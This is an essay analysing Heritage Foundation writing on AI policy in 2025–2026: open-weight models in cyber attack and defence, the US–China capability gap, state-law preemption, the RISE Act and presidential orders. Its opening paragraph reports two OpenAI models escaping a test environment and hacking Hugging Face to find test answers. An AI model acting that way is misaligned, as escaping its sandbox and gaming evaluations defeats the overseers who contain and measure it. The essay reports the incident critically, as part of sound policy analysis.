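A month after the paper appeared, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the models got out through a vulnerability they had found, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to OpenAI's tests. The models were only trying to score well, but the incident is an example of the behaviour that the technical case predicts. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, so the incident is far from proof that AI could end human control for good.

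### Open models in attack and defence

Swanson drew a different lesson from the incident, writing in his July article that "good AI can counter bad AI". He said Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to "repel the attack". Five weeks earlier, he and Richards had listed the idea of fighting dangerous AI with good AI among the accelerationists' beliefs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a narrower role for GLM-5.2. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models that ran on their developers' servers, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the forensic analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data in-house. This is good evidence for Swanson's view that defenders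 need open models. It also partly answers Cochrane and Dorsey's earlier warning that a Chinese AI service was sending users' data to China, since a company that runs an open model itself can keep its data on its own machines.

GLM-5.2's lack of refusals also helps attackers. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the model offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even if Z.ai added safeguards, users could remove them from a downloaded copy.

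Swanson's broader evidence was that advanced models had already found and patched thousands of unknown software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports this. The review covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations to secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch cautioned that the rise might reflect heavy spending on the search as well as a better model, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

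The model's clearer advance was in exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13). It concluded that wide release would probably force organisations to patch their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. This counts against Swanson's claim that safety advocates overestimate what the models can do.

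Defenders can gain a lot from cheap AI. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month-long project in which nine government organisations spent £13,000 on model use to search their own systems for weaknesses, then fixed all the critical ones.

But finding a flaw is only part of defence. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported how Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the imbalance in September 2026. An attacking system gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defending system often has no such signal, and it works on live networks, where a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each step.

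Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed their low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The centre's findings also give Swanson some support, because the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. Closed models were also part of the problem. Still, open models were helping attackers when Chismon thought automated defence was not ready for organisations to rely on. The evidence supports Swanson's claim that AI can help defenders, but not his confidence that competition between models will be enough to protect them.

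### How close were the Chinese models?

Swanson's case against safety controls also depended on China's progress in AI. He wrote that China was "no longer nine months behind" and had "nearly caught up", citing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If he is right, holding back an American model achieves little, because attackers can soon download a Chinese equivalent.

Some private tests supported his view. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that, in evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating cyber incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

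Swanson was right that the gap had narrowed, but government testers found it wider than he claimed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was, under its earlier name, a partner in the agreement that Denton had attacked. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The American institute's successor, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier, in December 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 also remained well behind on cyber exploits.

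Part of China's progress may also depend on American models. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment. If the researchers are right, how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones is only weak evidence that they could soon overtake them.

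A gap of several months still matters for policy because it gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before a comparable model is free to download. Controls on an American model cannot permanently keep its abilities from attackers, and AISI warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Whether the extra time justifies the burden on American developers depends on how much patching gets done, which Swanson did not address.

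## What did Heritage want from Congress, the states and the courts?

Heritage's writers distrusted safety rules for the largest models, but in 2025 they defended many other AI laws, especially state laws protecting children. Their main dispute that year was with other Republicans, who wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version threatened the federal broadband money of states that enforced such laws. Supporters argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China.

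Daniel Cochrane opposed the moratorium in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (9 June 2025). He first objected that it was too broad, because it covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, and he thought this could include TikTok's For You feed. The moratorium might therefore also block laws in at least 12 states that required parental consent or age checks before minors could use social media. He also defended laws written for AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, and Utah makes companies tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. His argument about workers was weaker. He cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push unemployment as high as 20% within five years, but apart from the ELVIS Act he named no state law that protected anyone's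 job or pay.

Cochrane thought California and Colorado were imposing European-style rules that hurt small companies and open-model developers, and he asked Congress for "narrow, targeted limits" on bills that copied those rules. He did not explain how Congress should define such bills.

Annie Chestnut Tutor, a policy analyst at Heritage's technology centre, pointed out a practical flaw in the Senate's funding threat in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (2025). California, with a $325 billion budget, could give up the broadband money and keep regulating, but a state with a $4 billion budget could not. An equal split of the $42.45 billion programme among 50 states would give each about $850 million, which is 0.3% of California's yearly budget and 21% of the smaller state's. The real shares were not equal, and the grants were not yearly, but the difference is large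 enough to support Tutor's point. The threat would have put the most pressure on the conservative states whose laws its sponsors objected to least.

Heritage's position as an institution was less clear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* attributed Cochrane's words to the Heritage Foundation itself. But Dupré's Futurism article, *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety*, reported that Heritage Action, the foundation's advocacy arm, had endorsed the budget bill that contained the moratorium. The endorsement is weak evidence that Heritage Action wanted the moratorium, because a group can back a huge tax and spending bill while disliking one section of it. It does suggest that passing the bill mattered more to the organisation than stopping the moratorium.

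On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, after a five-year compromise had failed, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Wes Hodges and Cochrane later said the "pro-family right" had been strong enough to block it. Conservative opposition probably mattered, but 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also objected.

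### From state laws to a national standard

Hodges and Cochrane proposed an alternative to the moratorium in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Congress would let the federal government and the states issue "AI charters", which companies could choose to join. A company with a charter would get some protection from civil lawsuits if it met the issuer's conditions on matters such as child safety, transparency and ideological bias. Other states could not impose conflicting rules on the subjects the charter covered. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for example, California could not impose stricter rules on those subjects.

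Hodges and Cochrane compared the charter plan to incorporation, since a company incorporated in Delaware follows Delaware law on certain internal affairs wherever it does business. But internal affairs are mostly dealings between a company's directors and its shareholders. The company must still obey California's consumer laws when it sells to Californians. Under the charter plan, Texas could set the rules for a chatbot used by children in California, whose parents have no vote in Texas. This would also be preemption, but by another state's law instead of federal law. They foresaw that states might compete by lowering their standards and proposed minimum federal protections to prevent it, but did not say what those protections should be.

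Republican leaders tried again in December 2025 to preempt state AI laws, but Congress refused to include preemption in the annual defence bill. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) described this second defeat as significant for the White House. Trump then signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December. The next day, in *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* (2025), Hodges compared preemption without federal rules to abolishing state speed limits before the federal government had decided whether it wanted any, though he accepted that worries about a patchwork of state laws were legitimate. Four days later, Autumn Dorsey argued that Congress should pass federal standards first and then preempt the state laws that conflicted with them.

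Swanson and Richards sounded different in their June 2026 Heritage Foundation paper. They were "thankful" that the federal system divides power, but warned that "conflicting and ill-considered state laws" would end America's competitive edge. They did not name any such law or estimate its cost. They also cited a forecast that American companies would invest $7.6 trillion in AI computing and power over five years, which suggests that investors did not expect the states to stop this spending. In July, Swanson complained of "thousands of anti-AI bills" in state legislatures.

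This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, though the change is large. Heritage writers in 2025 had already wanted Congress to restrain some states, and Swanson and Richards did not ask Congress to override state law. But Cochrane and Hodges had called the states laboratories of democracy and treated the largest companies as the main threat. Swanson and Richards asked whether conservatives could avoid "screeds against 'Big Tech'", which could describe some of the centre's own earlier articles.

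New staff are the most likely reason the 2026 pieces differ from those of 2025. None of the 2025 authors signed the 2026 pieces, and Swanson distrusted AI regulation before he joined Heritage. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, had also joined the centre as a visiting fellow in March 2026 (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Heritage has not announced a change of policy on preemption, so a legislator could cite either group's position as Heritage's own.

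### Lawsuits, chatbots and children

Dorsey argued against preemption by comparing it to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. She argued that Section 230 had left social media companies unaccountable, and that preempting state AI laws without replacing them would repeat the mistake.

The comparison is loose because Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits, whereas the moratorium was aimed at state regulation. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the moratorium would also have blocked suits over injuries and deaths, but its members earn their living from such suits. It is also unsettled whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) explains that the law protects a platform that carries someone else's words, but a chatbot produces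 its own. If courts decide that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots, AI companies will already be easier to sue than social media companies were.

Most of the harms that worried Heritage's writers involved children. In *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* (2025), Tutor and Dorsey found that some companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, were rated as suitable for four-year-olds in Apple's app store. They cited sexually explicit conversations between Meta's chatbot and minors, and the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. They wanted states and Congress to require at least age verification.

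The sexual conversations are their strongest evidence, because anyone can read what the chatbot produced. Their claim that social media had caused a rise in anxiety and depression rested on a correlation, which cannot by itself show what harm chatbots do. They also relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexually explicit websites. The decision supports age checks for sexual chatbots, but it is less clear that it would support them for a companion that mostly makes ordinary conversation.

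Hodges argued for such rules on the grounds that lawsuits are important after someone has been hurt, but relying on them alone abandons the government's duty to prevent "proven, anticipatable harm". Supporters of Biden's reporting rules made a similar argument about biological weapons, although Hodges could reply that chatbots had already harmed children.

### What the RISE Act would do

Dorsey's model for passing standards before preemption was the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. The choice is odd because Dorsey wanted AI companies held accountable, and the stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) is to "establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers".

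The immunity covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, limitations and safeguards, and the specification gives the instructions that shape the system's behaviour. The developer may redact trade secrets in the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction. It must also tell professionals about the product's known limits and how it fails.

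Suppose a doctor relies on a qualifying product that overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, and the patient falls ill. The patient could still sue the doctor, whom the bill does not protect. A negligence claim against the developer would fail because the bill overrides state law on such claims. The developer could be held liable only if it had acted recklessly or wilfully, committed fraud, or knowingly misrepresented the product. It would also have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new fault. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update.

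The bill combines federal standards with preemption, as Dorsey said, but the standards are voluntary. A developer that published nothing would break no law and would face the same lawsuits as before. The bill also does not address the harms to children that Dorsey described, because a teenager talking to a companion chatbot is not a professional's client. It neither protects the company from the parents' lawsuit nor requires the company to make the chatbot safer.

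The case for the immunity is respectable. Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that this uncertainty discourages investment. Patients and clients might also benefit from the published documents. But a developer has less reason to fix a fault when the law lets it describe the fault instead.

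Heritage's writers appear to have taken no position on whether AI companies should face product liability, which holds makers responsible for defective goods, or strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Other conservatives have taken a position. *The Hammurabi solution to AI* (Carroll, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, used strict liability in the ancient Babylonian code as a model for AI law. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat chatbots as products and let people sue companies that failed to take "reasonable care" in designing them, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI*. That bill would have fit Dorsey's argument much better than the RISE Act. Apart from her endorsement, the closest Heritage's writers came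 to a liability policy was the charter plan, which would also have reduced companies' exposure to lawsuits.

### Does regulation build trust?

Dorsey also argued that regulation would help the United States compete with China. She wrote that Americans have to trust AI before they will use it, while China can order its people to use it. She reported that 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. In a KPMG survey, 81% of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. She cited Census figures showing that only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI, and thought the country could gain a lot if the government won people's trust.

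The surveys are weak evidence for this. People readily agree that they would trust a product more if the law made it safer, but their answer doesn't show that they would use it more or notice the law. The Chinese figure doesn't fit her explanation either. A government can compel people to use AI, but that would not explain why so many of them think well of it.

Businesses have since adopted AI without the federal law Dorsey wanted. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that a quarter of American businesses now used it, again citing the Census Bureau. The two figures may not come from identical questions, so the exact rise is uncertain. Some states had their own rules, and adoption might have grown even faster with a general federal AI law, but rapid growth evidently didn't require one. Her argument may hold better for parents choosing a chatbot for a child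 than for companies buying software, because a company can test a product and negotiate a contract.

### Two judgements of Trump's orders

Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list laws worth challenging. States with "onerous" laws could lose broadband money, much as they would have under the Senate's moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found the order vague about its targets and noted that the order named only one law, Colorado's AI Act.

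In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* (2025), Heritage lawyers Thomas Jipping and John Malcolm agreed that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies, especially startups. They called a national framework "possible, even laudable", but doubted the order's legal basis. Congress had passed no law for the order to enforce, so the administration seemed to be relying on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws that interfere with trade between states, even when Congress has not legislated on the matter.

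That doctrine mainly forbids states to favour their own businesses over outsiders, and Jipping and Malcolm noted that state AI laws treat both alike. They also cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. The pork producers had complained that one state was raising costs across the country, but the Court held that such costs were not enough to strike down the ban. AI companies make a similar complaint about California. Jipping and Malcolm's reading is persuasive, and it leaves Congress as the surer route to preemption, because federal statutes override conflicting state laws under the Constitution's supremacy clause.

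They also worried that officials could interpret words like "onerous" and "excessive" to cover almost any state law, including laws protecting children. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said at the signing that the administration would not challenge child safety laws. Denton had made a similar complaint about loose wording in Biden's order, so Heritage's staff applied the same standard to both presidents on this point.

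Jipping and Malcolm also assessed Biden's order itself, which Heritage rarely did, nearly eleven months after Trump had revoked it. They thought its language on equity showed that Biden meant to use AI for an ideological agenda. They grouped the order with laws that make developers alter truthful outputs or that unconstitutionally compel them to disclose information. The order did compel disclosures, but its reporting rules did not require developers to change a model's outputs.

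Swanson was blunter about Trump's actions in June 2026, writing that the White House had "bypassed its own executive order". The order, which Trump signed that month, set up a voluntary 30-day review in which companies could share their most advanced models with federal agencies before release. But on 12 June the administration suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees, as Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic shut both models down.

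The criticism is fair. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, also concluded that the controls had turned a voluntary review into a compulsory one. But Swanson's article, published on 30 July, did not mention that the government had already lifted the controls. They had lasted a little over two weeks, according to The American Conservative. He also did not say whether export laws allowed the controls, the kind of question Jipping and Malcolm had raised about the December order.

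### The federal bills of 2026

Also in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, ArcaMax reported, which was close to the bargain Dorsey had proposed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Swanson and Richards did not mention the draft in their discussion of federal and state regulation, published the same month.

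In July a bipartisan group introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, which proposed audits and transparency reports for leading developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By December there were two competing proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

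No Heritage response to any of them has been found. By comparison, the Cato Institute's Juan Londono was already advising the new Congress in November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), he pointed out that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who preferred light regulation, and he saw this as an opportunity to pass a modest law.

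Heritage's earlier statements give reasons both to support and to oppose these bills. Cochrane and Hodges objected to preemption that left families unprotected, and these bills would leave stronger state laws in place. But that would also preserve the patchwork that worried Swanson and Richards. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is a form of the licensing that Swanson opposed in 2023. Heritage's writers have taken no position that applies to the SAFE AI Act's liability rule.
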